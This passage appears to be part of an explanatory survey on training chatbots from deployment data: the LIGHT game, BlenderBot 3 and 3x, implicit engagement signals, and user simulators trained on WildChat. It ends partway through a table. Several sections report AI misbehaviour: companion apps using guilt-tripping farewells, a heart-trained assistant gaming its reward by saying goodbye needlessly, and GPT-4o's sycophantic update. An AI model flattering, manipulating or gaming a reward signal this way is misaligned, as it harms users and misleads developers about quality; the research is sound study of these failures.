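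These ratios may not apply elsewhere. According to a footnote in Shuster and colleagues' published version, the price per message is based on all 462,000 messages in the game, half of which came from bots. Only the human turns serve as imitation targets, so each usable example cost about two fifths as much as a crowdsourced one. The price also covers only the advertising, not the crowdsourced conversations that the first models needed or the work of building and running a game that people wanted to play. The eightfold saving applies to accuracy on conversations from that game, where player messages have an obvious advantage.

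Training on a mix of crowdsourced and player messages worked best. A model trained on equal shares of each reached 87.2 per cent, more than one trained on all the player data alone, so the crowdworkers still contributed something that the players didn't.

Better chatbots also make player data cheaper. People who enjoy an episode tend to play another, so the same advertising budget produces more messages. Testing a poor model is expensive because it drives players away.

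### Did people keep playing?

The game let the researchers measure enjoyment without asking players about it. For each episode, the system picked a chatbot at random from a pool and recorded whether the player went on to another episode. The share who did is the continue rate. Because the choice was random, the researchers could attribute differences in this rate to the models rather than to the players who happened to get them.

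Continue rates in Round 2 ranged from about 68 to 75 per cent. The researchers averaged over the other differences between models to estimate the effect of each change.

| Change to the chatbot | Change in continue rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Adding player messages from Round 1 to the training data | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Using 622 million parameters instead of 90 million | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
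| Training against repetition | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Adjusting how specific the replies are | +2.5 ± 1.1 |

If a player continues with probability c after every episode, she plays 1/(1 − c) episodes on average. An increase in c from 72 to 73.3 per cent would mean about 5 per cent more episodes per player. This effect is modest, and the evidence for it comes from pooling several comparisons. In all four pairs of models that differed only in their training data, the model trained on player messages had the higher continuation rate, by between 0.7 and 1.9 points, but the margins of error within each pair overlapped.

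Other changes mattered at least as much. Training against repetition uses earlier messages from the same conversation as wrong answers, so that the model learns not to choose them again. Adjusting specificity changes the scores of candidate replies according to how rare their words are, which helps to avoid bland replies. The published individual rates suggest gains of 1.7 and 1.2 points from these two changes, which are smaller than the gains in the table but still about as large as the gain from 50,982 new training examples. Giving players a choice of what to do after an episode, instead of a single option, raised the continue rate by 3.3 ± 1.6 points without any change to the model.

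The published live results stop at Round 2, so there are no continue rates to show whether the further rise in accuracy in Round 3 made the game more enjoyable.

### The larger model that bored people

The larger models did better on the automatic measures, but players left them sooner, so a rise in accuracy can't replace a live test. To find out why players left sooner, Shuster and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk to a small and a large model, both trained on crowdsourced and player data, and to mark faults in each reply. The workers held about 90 conversations with each model.

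| Fault, as a share of replies | 90 million parameters | 622 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Wrong character or location | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Off topic | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Repetitive or boring | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The larger model made fewer mistakes of every kind except being dull, and its replies were two words shorter on average. Crowdworkers rated the two models almost equally fun, at 3.67 and 3.69, but players, who were free to leave, clearly preferred the smaller one. The crowdworkers' ratings alone would not have revealed this difference. The researchers plausibly suggested that people can forgive a mistake if the conversation is fun, but have little reason to stay when it is boring.

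The finding doesn't mean that larger models are generally less enjoyable. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots on Chai, a chat app, with at least 10,000 users each. Three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters each held users' attention less well than GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion. But a mixture of the three, with one picked at random for each reply, did better than GPT-3.5. Variety may explain both results, since the mixture had more than any single model and the larger LIGHT model had too little.

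The continue rate is also a limited measure of quality, because it records whether a player goes on to the next episode but not whether she comes back the following week. On Chai, longer conversations did go along with people coming back. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used signals from users' behaviour to filter a chatbot's replies, which lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and increased the share of users who returned by more than 30 per cent. But *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the chatbot Zo, found that people who had very long sessions started fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a chatbot could keep someone talking for a long time and still make her less likely to return.

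Training a model to maximise such a signal carries a further risk. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. Its scores agreed well with those of a model trained on annotators' preferences, but they decided against optimising their chatbots directly for users' reactions. One reason was that people react differently in different kinds of conversation, so a model can predict their reactions well by recognising a romantic role-play, say, without judging the reply. Shuster and colleagues avoided this problem by using the continue rate only to compare chatbots, not to train them.

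### Careless players

The method depends on engaged partners, but some players were hardly engaged. About 4 per cent of the training episodes had fewer than six stars, which means the player left before the end. Another 12 per cent had exactly six, so the player finished but earned the minimum every time.

To test whether episodes with more stars made better training data, the researchers sorted the data by the total number of stars in each episode and took 10,000 messages from each level. They then trained a separate model on each sample together with all the crowdsourced data. Accuracy on game conversations rose with the number of stars in the training episodes. So did accuracy on crowdsourced conversations, from 86.59 per cent with six-star episodes to 87.11 per cent with sixteen-star ones.

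When the researchers discarded the low-scoring episodes, accuracy on game conversations fell.

| Episodes kept for training | hits@1/20 |
| --- | --- |
| All | 87.06% |
| Six stars or more | 86.69% |
| Nine stars or more | 85.38% |

The two findings are compatible because the first compares equal amounts of data, while in the second the developer discards data without replacing it. The model may learn less from a careless player's messages than from a careful player's, but it can still learn something from them. The first drop is small and might be noise, but the second is larger, at 1.7 points.

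The researchers' choice of test conversations makes the second finding more convincing and the first less so. Both the validation set used here and the final test set contain only complete episodes with at least nine stars. A model trained only on episodes with nine stars or more still did worse than a model trained on everything, even though its training data was the same kind of conversation as the test. But the same choice gives high-scoring samples an advantage when equal amounts of data are compared. That advantage was smaller on the crowdsourced conversations, which weren't selected this way.

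The acting score may also have mislabelled much useful data. Any message outside the model's top 2,000 candidates got one star, whether it was lazy or merely surprising, and a model can often learn most from surprising messages. This may be why filtering hurt here but helped Hancock and colleagues slightly. Their classifier removed complaints, which a chatbot shouldn't imitate, whereas a low acting score can have many causes. If users are honest but the quality of their messages varies, the safest course is probably to keep nearly everything and remove only messages with a specific, recognisable fault.

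Bot turns make much worse training targets than careless players' messages. Besides the loss of accuracy described earlier, training on bot turns instead of human turns raised the generative model's perplexity on game conversations from 12.05 to 15.15. Shuster and colleagues also trained a generative model on both kinds of message, with a special token marking whether a person or a bot had written each one. When they used the model, they always gave it the token for a person. Its perplexity was 12.10 on game conversations, almost the same as with human turns alone, and slightly better on crowdsourced conversations (13.60 against 13.71). Bot turns did little harm when they were marked, but they didn't help much either.

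### Favourable conditions

The game suited imitation unusually well. Its characters often have unequal roles, such as a king who gives orders and a servant who obeys, but the conversation is still symmetric because the bot may play the king in a later conversation. It can learn how a king might talk from the lines of a player in that role.

The players also had little reason to sabotage the chatbots, and the safety classifier screened what they wrote. The finding that low-scoring episodes help therefore applies to players who were bored, hurried or bad at acting. It doesn't show what would happen if many players tried to teach the bots something harmful.

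The experiment also didn't test what a bot might write after learning from the players, because every deployed model could only choose from replies that the researchers had vetted. Bad training data could make such a model choose an unsuitable reply, but not compose a new insult. The generative models could compose their own replies, but the researchers measured only how well they predicted human messages. Shuster and colleagues later used the players' conversations to train BlenderBot 3, a bot that composed its own replies and was open to the public. But those conversations were one of about twenty training datasets, so we can't tell from the bot's performance how much they contributed.

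## BlenderBot 3: what a public chatbot's conversations can teach

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and invited adults in the United States to talk to it about anything they liked. It could search the internet and keep notes on what a user had told it. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters. Shuster and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot on these conversations and to release them so that researchers outside Meta could study them.

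Before chatting, users had to confirm that they were over 18, acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and could say untrue or offensive things, and agree not to deliberately provoke it into offensive remarks. They also agreed to leave out names, addresses and other personal details. The terms let Meta release selected conversations for research. Sharing was the default, but users could withhold a conversation by unticking a box that stayed on the screen.

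Users could give any bot message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could pick a reason from a menu, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, much as the self-feeding chatbot had. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later released more than 353,000 of the shared conversations, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. In the part of the data they studied, 31 per cent of users gave some feedback, but they rated fewer than one bot message in twenty.

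### Why training ran in batches

Hearing (2022) reported in Fortune, in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, that within days of its launch BlenderBot 3 had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. In a note added to the launch post by Shuster and colleagues, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, admitted that the offensive replies were painful to see but argued that public demonstrations were needed to make such systems robust.

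Users couldn't have taught the bot these things. Nothing they typed changed the model's parameters during the chat, and the researchers trained it in large batches, long after the conversations took place. Whatever it said in its first week came from its earlier training, its internet searches or the conversation it was having.

Shuster and colleagues gave a safety reason for separating training from use. People may try to teach a chatbot falsehoods or abuse, and no detection method is perfect. They therefore said that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations before studying how the training affected its safety. There would be no time for that study if the model learned while people were using it.

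How people reached the website also affected what they said. Before the launch, the researchers attracted some users with a small advertising campaign. Those users had far fewer hostile conversations than the people who came after the press coverage, many of whom wanted to discuss divisive politics, Facebook or Meta's chief executive. Xu and colleagues thought that a system's design also affects how users behave, and that LIGHT's players behaved well partly because they were given a character to play.

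### What the human turns could be used for

The BlenderBot 3 report warns that a model can imitate human turns directly only where the conversation is symmetric. Small talk is symmetric, but people could also use BlenderBot 3 as an assistant. The same user might chat about her weekend and then ask for a recipe, and the log wouldn't mark where the small talk ended.

Xu and colleagues trained the successor, BlenderBot 3x, mainly on BlenderBot 3's own messages. To keep the new model from copying the old one's mistakes, they first sorted these messages into good and bad, which required labels.

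Most of those labels were explicit. Three crowdworkers judged each of about 23,000 messages as good or bad, and users had supplied another 94,428 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers combined these labels with existing datasets of safe and unsafe messages to train a reward model, a classifier that estimates whether people would call a message good. This model could then label all the bot turns that nobody had rated.

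The human turns had several smaller roles.

- They stayed in the contexts, so the model still learned to reply to what real users write.
- About 7,000 of them were among the messages that the crowdworkers judged, and so helped to train the reward model.
- The researchers tried them as imitation targets in one comparison, described below, but left them out of the final recipe.
- They helped to identify hostile users, whose conversations the researchers trusted less.

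The researchers didn't use a user's response as evidence about the bot message before it. If a user typed "what??" but didn't press the thumbs-down button, her confusion didn't affect how the system labelled the message that confused her.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were much less useful than crowdworkers' judgements. A reward model trained on all of the roughly 79,000 user ratings in the training set matched crowdworkers' judgements 80.7 per cent of the time. One trained on just 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5 per cent. With 19,312 crowdworker labels, accuracy was 88.8 per cent, and adding the user ratings raised it only to 88.9. The test favours crowdworker labels because it treats crowdworkers' judgements as correct. But the two groups did often disagree. Crowdworkers approved of 53 per cent of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical.

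BlenderBot 3x therefore still depended on labels. The reward model could extend the paid judgements and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to 2.7 million bot turns, far more than anyone would have paid to label by hand.

### Learning from good and bad replies

When the reward model classified a bot turn as good, the researchers trained the new model to produce it in the usual way. For bad turns, they used a method called the Cringe loss. For each token of the bad message, this method picks another token that is likely under the model and trains the model to make it more probable than the original. Suppose the reward model classifies as bad the remark that sunshine makes all the difference on a hike. The new model might then learn to give "company" a higher probability than "sunshine", although nobody has said that "company" would be right.

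Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the data in a 3-billion-parameter model. They measured how many of its replies the reward model rated as good, and how much the wording overlapped with replies supplied by laboratory members.

| Added training data | Replies approved by the reward model | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All human turns | 79.0% | 15.27 |
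| All bot turns | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot turns with users' thumbs | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot turns the reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Bot turns the reward model called good or bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

In the second round, the researchers had the improved model write new replies, labelled them with the reward model and trained on them as well. The improvement suggests that it helps to correct a model's current mistakes as well as its predecessor's. Fresh feedback helped the self-feeding chatbot in a similar way.

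The results for unsorted data are the reverse of those from LIGHT. Here, training on human turns made the model worse, and training on bot turns helped a little. One reason is that the right answer in the earlier tests was a human's message, while in this one it was what the bot should say. Another is that about a third of the human turns were bad, according to crowdworkers. The small model may also have gained from imitating a better one, because many of the logged replies came from the 175-billion-parameter version. The comparison didn't include human turns filtered by the reward model, so imitation might still have worked with the bad messages removed.

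The reward model's scores also overstate how well the method works, because the same reward model had selected the training data. A chatbot could learn to score higher without becoming any better to talk to. Word overlap, which doesn't have this problem, rose much less.

### What people thought of the new model

Human ratings provide stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues applied the method to the full-sized model in three rounds and had crowdworkers judge its replies in 213 logged conversations that it had not trained on. The share of good replies rose from 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3 to 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 per cent after successive rounds. Some of the later gains may have come from other changes, such as rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the researchers added after looking at the first round's errors.

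They also put the new model on the public website, where users gave feedback in 957 conversations. Thumbs-up rose from 2.12 to 3.47 per cent of bot messages, and thumbs-down fell from 1.63 to 1.40 per cent. Users' ratings therefore also favoured the new model, though most users rated nothing and the drop in thumbs-down was small.

Most of the remaining faults were replies that made no sense or strayed off topic. Crowdworkers found fewer nonsensical replies than before (2.5 per cent, down from 4.6), but users flagged slightly more (0.52 per cent, up from 0.38). Users also complained more often of repetition. These percentages represent few messages, so the differences may be due to chance.

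Training the smaller model only on replies that the reward model had labelled did not make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8 per cent of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2 per cent before the training. The researchers suggested that the reward model's labels reflected too many other qualities, and that some of the replies it labelled as good were unsafe. They then worked on safety separately, using the Cringe loss on known unsafe replies. These show a model what to avoid but not what to say, and the model often became incoherent.

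Giving the model something to say worked much better. The researchers paired unsafe conversations with a reply that named the sensitive topic and politely suggested changing the subject. They also trained the model not to make this suggestion in harmless conversations, because without that training it changed the subject too often. With both kinds of example, over 99 per cent of its replies were safe even in the most hostile conversations, and the reward model still rated 90.4 per cent of its replies in general as good.

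The public conversations were most clearly useful for improving the separate safety filter, which checks messages before the bot sends them. The developers had trained the original filter on crowdsourced conversations and web comments. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 at spotting unsafe messages in similar datasets, but only 51 on the public conversations. Training on labelled examples from the public conversations raised this to 98. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original filter had been running on the website, so the unsafe bot messages in the logs were ones it had already missed. Still, the developers most needed to fix those mistakes, and they could hardly have found them without letting the public use the bot.

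### The next message as evidence

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the same public conversations to test what a model could learn from people's replies alone. They had 3.1 million human turns, collected between August 2022 and January 2023. They treated each one as evidence about the bot turn before it, and didn't train a model to imitate any of them.

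The method has three steps.

1. A rule labels each bot turn in the logs as good or bad by looking at what the user did next.
2. A classifier learns to predict that label from the bot turn and the conversation before it. It doesn't see the user's next message, because in actual use that message doesn't exist yet.
3. When the chatbot needs a reply, it writes 20 candidates, and the system sends the one to which the classifier gives the highest score.

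The chatbot itself doesn't change. All the learning is in the classifier r, and the system sends

the candidate c, out of 20, with the highest r(c, conversation so far)

where r is the estimated probability that the user will react in the desired way. Nobody has to judge any of the user's conversations, although the sentiment and emotion rules rely on existing models that had learned from labelled text.

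The table below lists the rules and the label the bot's mistaken remark about sunshine in the hiking chat would get under each. These labels assume that the hiker replied "No, it poured, and we ate our sandwiches in the car", which has 11 words. The last column shows how often the classifier predicted the label correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Signal | A bot turn is good if the next human turn | Verdict on the blunder | Accuracy |
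| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reply | exists | good | 67.8% |
| 20 words | has at least 20 words | bad | 76.1% |
| 5 words | has at least 5 words | good | 62.4% |
| Not negative | has at least 5 words and a positive or neutral tone | unclear | 60.3% |
| Positive | has at least 5 words and a positive tone | bad | 67.0% |
| Joy | has at least 5 words and expresses joy | bad | 67.5% |

The researchers required at least five words for the emotional signals because the models that detect sentiment and emotion work poorly on very short messages. They also tried counting all the messages or words the user wrote in the rest of the conversation, but dropped these totals because the classifiers predicted them correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. For anger and disgust, the figure was about 55 per cent.

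The weak predictions are unsurprising. Whether someone writes a long message depends on her mood, typing habits and free time, and the classifier's only evidence of these is the earlier conversation. Hancock and colleagues' satisfaction classifier had an easier task because its input included the user's reaction. But a weak classifier can still help choose among 20 candidates if it is right more often than not about which is better.

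### Which replies people preferred

Pang and colleagues used the public BlenderBot model with 3 billion parameters as their baseline. They showed crowdworkers a conversation with two possible replies, one from the baseline and one chosen by a classifier, and asked which was better. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers also had the language model GPT-3.5 check 200 replies of each kind for unwanted qualities. On these simpler judgements, it agreed with the researchers more than 90 per cent of the time.

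The two preference columns in the table don't add up to 100 because the rest were ties. The "Most probable" row is a control in which the system sent the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability.

| How the system chose | Preferred new reply | Preferred baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
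| Most probable | 30.0% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| Any reply | 32.0% | 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| 20 words | 43.0% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| 5 words | 36.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Not negative | 37.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive | 38.0% | 31.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joy | 36.5% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing replies likely to draw a response of at least 20 words gave the largest improvement. People preferred the new reply in 43 per cent of cases and the baseline in 31 per cent. The joy signal also produced a statistically significant gain, with people preferring the new reply in 36.5 per cent of cases and the baseline in 27 per cent. So people's responses contain information about the quality of a reply, and a system can extract it without asking them for feedback.

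The gains are less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers began with 100 comparisons for each signal and collected another 100 only where the early results looked promising, so a signal that did well early by chance was more likely to count as a success. Compared with the control, the 20-word signal led by a smaller margin, 37 per cent to 29.5, and joy led by only 33 to 29, a gap that could easily be chance. Part of the benefit may therefore come from picking one reply out of 20 instead of sending the first. The crowdworkers also judged single replies in other people's conversations, and the study didn't test whether users enjoyed talking to the new system.

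Choosing replies likely to get any answer at all brought no improvement, partly because the classifier already predicted that users would answer nearly all of the baseline's replies. It gave those replies an average score of 0.957, and picking the best of 20 raised this to 0.999. The small differences in score had little to do with quality.

### Side effects

The any-reply signal didn't improve the replies, but it made more of them controversial (24.5 per cent, up from 17) and unfriendly (12.5 per cent, up from 9). Pang and colleagues suggested that a provocative message may prompt someone to reply again. The joy signal halved the share of controversial replies, from 17 to 8.5 per cent.

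With 200 replies in each group, these changes amount to 15 more controversial replies in one case and 17 fewer in the other, so their exact sizes are uncertain. But related signals had consistent effects. All three emotional signals reduced both controversy and unfriendliness, and none of the signals based on replying or length reduced either.

Even the popular 20-word signal increased unfriendly replies to 12.5 per cent. A user may write at length because she is interested or because she is angry. When the researchers set aside replies that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, people preferred the 20-word system by a wider margin, 47.5 to 31.6 per cent. This suggests combining such a signal with a filter for known faults.

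Most of the signals also made the bot seek more information, usually by asking questions. Asking a question is an easy and often good way to get an answer, but some of the bot's questions had little to do with the conversation. With the joy signal, the share of replies that both sought information and were off topic rose from 3 to 8 per cent.

The joy signal has a less visible drawback. If someone tells the bot that her dog has died, a kind reply will probably get a sad answer, so the rule will count that reply as bad. Pang and colleagues pointed out that avoiding controversy might likewise prevent people from talking about injustice or everyday misfortunes.

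### Why a long conversation is weak evidence

Pang and colleagues' any-reply signal rests on the assumption that people leave because the last message was poor. That is sometimes true, but people also leave because dinner is ready or they got what they came for. In a conversation with an assistant, a user may stop after a perfect answer, or try the same question many more times after a bad one.

The problem with the any-reply rule is clearest when users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot. When the bot responds to a goodbye by wishing the user a pleasant evening, she normally doesn't answer, so the rule labels the bot's polite farewell as bad. If the bot had written that it wanted to tell her one more thing, she might have stayed to ask what it was,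 and the rule would have labelled that message as good.

Commercial chatbots do write such messages. De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, responded to 1,200 farewells. In 37 per cent of cases the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making her feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The study doesn't show whether the developers trained the apps on a signal like Pang and colleagues', but they earn money when people keep using the apps.

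The same researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept chatting out of curiosity or anger at being held back, not enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app. A system that learned from the length of conversations would have treated the farewells as a success.

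Still, the results from LIGHT and the chat app Chai showed that engagement has some value as evidence. In both cases the researchers looked at what people did over a longer period, or used the signal to compare finished models. The danger is greater when a system chooses every message by how likely it is to get a reply.

### When approval rewards the wrong thing

Signs of approval seem safer to train on than signs of attention, but a model can learn to exploit them too. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant partly on the heart symbols that users can attach to its messages. A heart is a deliberate judgement, so it is closer to a thumbs-up than to a follow-up message, but users give one to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which replies would get a heart, and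 used its score as one of three rewards, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

They then assigned users at random to different versions of the assistant. With a low weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent. With a weight three times as high, it rose by 28 per cent, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The replies became more cheerful, and the model started saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in one conversation the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart to a warm closing message, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one.

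A training signal based on replies would teach a chatbot to avoid goodbyes, while one based on hearts taught it to say goodbye too often. In both cases the model learns whatever tends to accompany the signal, which may have little to do with whether the message was good.

A more serious case came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

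The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. These are explicit labels, so the episode doesn't show the effects of learning from ordinary replies. The reward was also one of several changes OpenAI made at once, including to how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. Rewarding a model when users reply joyfully could also encourage flattery, since people often respond happily to unearned praise.

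Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the model. These measures reflect whether people like a model, and users liked this one, so the results did not reveal its flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update.

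## Assistants: imitating the user produces a simulated user

Conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants are asymmetric, so a model that imitates the human turns learns to behave like someone who needs an assistant.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real example. A user typed "To make the following website as an PDF", and ChatGPT listed the steps. The user asked "Can you do that for me?" ChatGPT apologised, explaining that it was a text-based AI, and the user left. The only user messages to imitate here are a request and an appeal for someone else to do the work, and neither would help the next person who wants a PDF.

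Developers normally train a chatbot on the assistant's side of the conversation, so someone has to supply good responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains that developers leave the user's messages out of the training targets so that the model learns to write responses and not queries.

Some researchers now deliberately build models that imitate users. Such a model, called a user simulator, asks questions, complains and gives short instructions. It is useless as an assistant, but it can play the user while a developer tests or trains one.

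### WildChat

Most of this work uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT, with no account needed, in exchange for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. In about a year from April 2023, the project gathered more than a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. A later release includes conversations up to July 2025.

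The research institute Ai2, which hosts the dataset, also describes WildLlama, a model trained on both sides of these conversations. WildLlama can predict either a user's prompt or an assistant's response, but it learned to act as an assistant by imitating ChatGPT, not the users.

WildChat contains less usable conversation than its size suggests. When Suh and colleagues removed conversations that opened with a frequently repeated phrase, the English part of the later release shrank from 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the collection period and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

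### Training a model to play the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the human turns in WildChat. They started with 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, including a prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations. They split the rest by user so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test data. This left 343,951 conversations for training, which gave 1,047,930 examples.

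The method is the one described at the start, with two additions. One is a short statement of what the user wants. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised the user's goal without the details, and the model learned to write messages that pursue it. Training therefore maximises

Σ log p(human turn | goal, everything said before it)

The goal lets a developer direct the simulator to a particular task. In early trials, a simulator without a goal was hard to direct, and one that received every detail repeated the details back.

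The other addition is a marker for the end of the conversation, which the model learns to produce after the assistant's last message. The PDF conversation would therefore give three examples, teaching the model to ask for the conversion, to respond to instructions by asking the assistant to do it, and to end the conversation after the apology.

Naous and colleagues trained two models this way, starting from versions of Meta's Llama 3 with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They called the larger one UserLM-8b. Microsoft, where they did the work, warns on the download page that the model "is not an assistant LM" and is unlikely to be useful to people who want help with a task.

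### How closely it resembles real users

The usual way to simulate a user is to tell an assistant to act like one. Naous and colleagues carefully instructed GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to be brief, spread their requests over several messages and make occasional typos. They compared these models with UserLM-8b on six tests. All figures are out of 100, and higher is better on every test except word overlap.

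| Test | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of words in opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | – | 63.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 | 0.04 |
| Leaving the assistant to answer the question | – | 94.0 | 38.9 | 80.2 |
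| Keeping to the goal when offered something else | – | 94.7 | 71.0 | 88.7 |

The fifth test shows most directly what imitation teaches. The simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, gave an answer in 61 per cent of cases, although the user was supposed to need help. UserLM-8b answered in only 6 per cent, which is good for a simulator, but an assistant that answered so rarely would be terrible.

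GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4o mini on three of the six tests, so a better assistant isn't necessarily better at simulating a user. Both models were trained to be helpful, and instructions to act otherwise only partly override that training. Other researchers had trained an earlier simulator on users' messages from a different dataset, and it scored about 98 on each of the last two tests, so the advantage of training on users' messages doesn't depend on one model or one dataset.

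Naous and colleagues point out that such detectors mostly learn to recognise the style of assistants. UserLM-8b's high score therefore shows that it doesn't write like an assistant, but is weaker evidence that it writes like a person.

UserLM-8b was also much better at predicting what real users wrote. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, its perplexity was 7.4 when given the user's goal, compared with 36.3 for the assistant version of the same Llama model. The goals came from summaries of the test conversations, so they may have revealed some of their content. Without the goals, the gap was still large, at 14.9 against 40.3.

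### Why it helped to start from a base model

A base model has learned only to predict text, much of it from the web. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of helpful answers. Naous and colleagues trained user simulators from both kinds of model and found that the ones trained from base models were generally better.

At 8 billion parameters, the simulator that started from a base model scored 80.2 on the detector test, and the one that started from an assistant scored 56.5. The simulator that started from a base model was also better at ending conversations and copied less of the stated goal, but the other was slightly better at keeping to its role and goal.

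The researchers' explanation is that a base model has read a lot of ordinary human writing, while an assistant has learned from polished, often machine-written answers that are unlike what users type. Training an assistant to play the user therefore has to undo some of what it learned. That would also explain why the larger of two assistants was the worse starting point, with a perplexity of 27.3 after training, compared with 18.5 for the smaller one.

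A user simulator doesn't have to be built from a base model, though. Suh and colleagues built theirs from assistants with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and these also learned to predict users' messages well.

### Testing an assistant on a simulated user

Human turns can still help improve an assistant indirectly. The developer trains a simulated user on them and then has the assistant talk to it, either to find the assistant's weaknesses or to train the assistant further.

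Naous and colleagues tried the first of these with 65 tasks, either mathematical word problems or short Python programs. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more, repeated itself and often added demands of its own, such as a name for the program. The researchers concluded that tests with a cooperative simulator overestimate how well assistants cope with real people.

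That is plausible, but the 17-point fall doesn't measure the size of the effect, because no real people attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o. UserLM-8b also passed on only about 76 per cent of the information in each task, compared with about 85 per cent for the GPT models, so the assistant sometimes lacked facts it needed. Microsoft acknowledges that some of the invented demands may have conflicted with the task.

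The researchers also had to restrict UserLM-8b to get usable conversations. They stopped it from ending the conversation, blocked some opening words and rejected exact repetitions. They also discarded any message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once. This length limit, which real users don't follow, made the assistant's job harder.

### Training an assistant on a simulated user

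Suh and colleagues tested whether practice with a simulator makes an assistant better for real people. They trained several copies of a small assistant with 3 billion parameters, changing only the simulator. Each copy held conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, with access to the simulated user's goal, which was hidden from the assistant. Training then strengthened the behaviour that led to high scores.

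The simulator therefore learned what users tend to do from the human turns, and the judges decided what counted as a good response. The method needs no human ratings, but it depends on the judges' opinions.

One simulator was trained on the human turns in WildChat. The other three were the same underlying model with instructions to play a user, each version more realistic than the last. The table shows how the assistants trained with these simulators did on two automatic tests. WildBench uses 1,024 real conversations from WildChat, each with a checklist of what a good reply should contain. The last column gives the assistants' average scores out of 100 in conversations with another simulator that was not used to train any of them.

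| Simulator used in training | WildBench items satisfied | Score with the second simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
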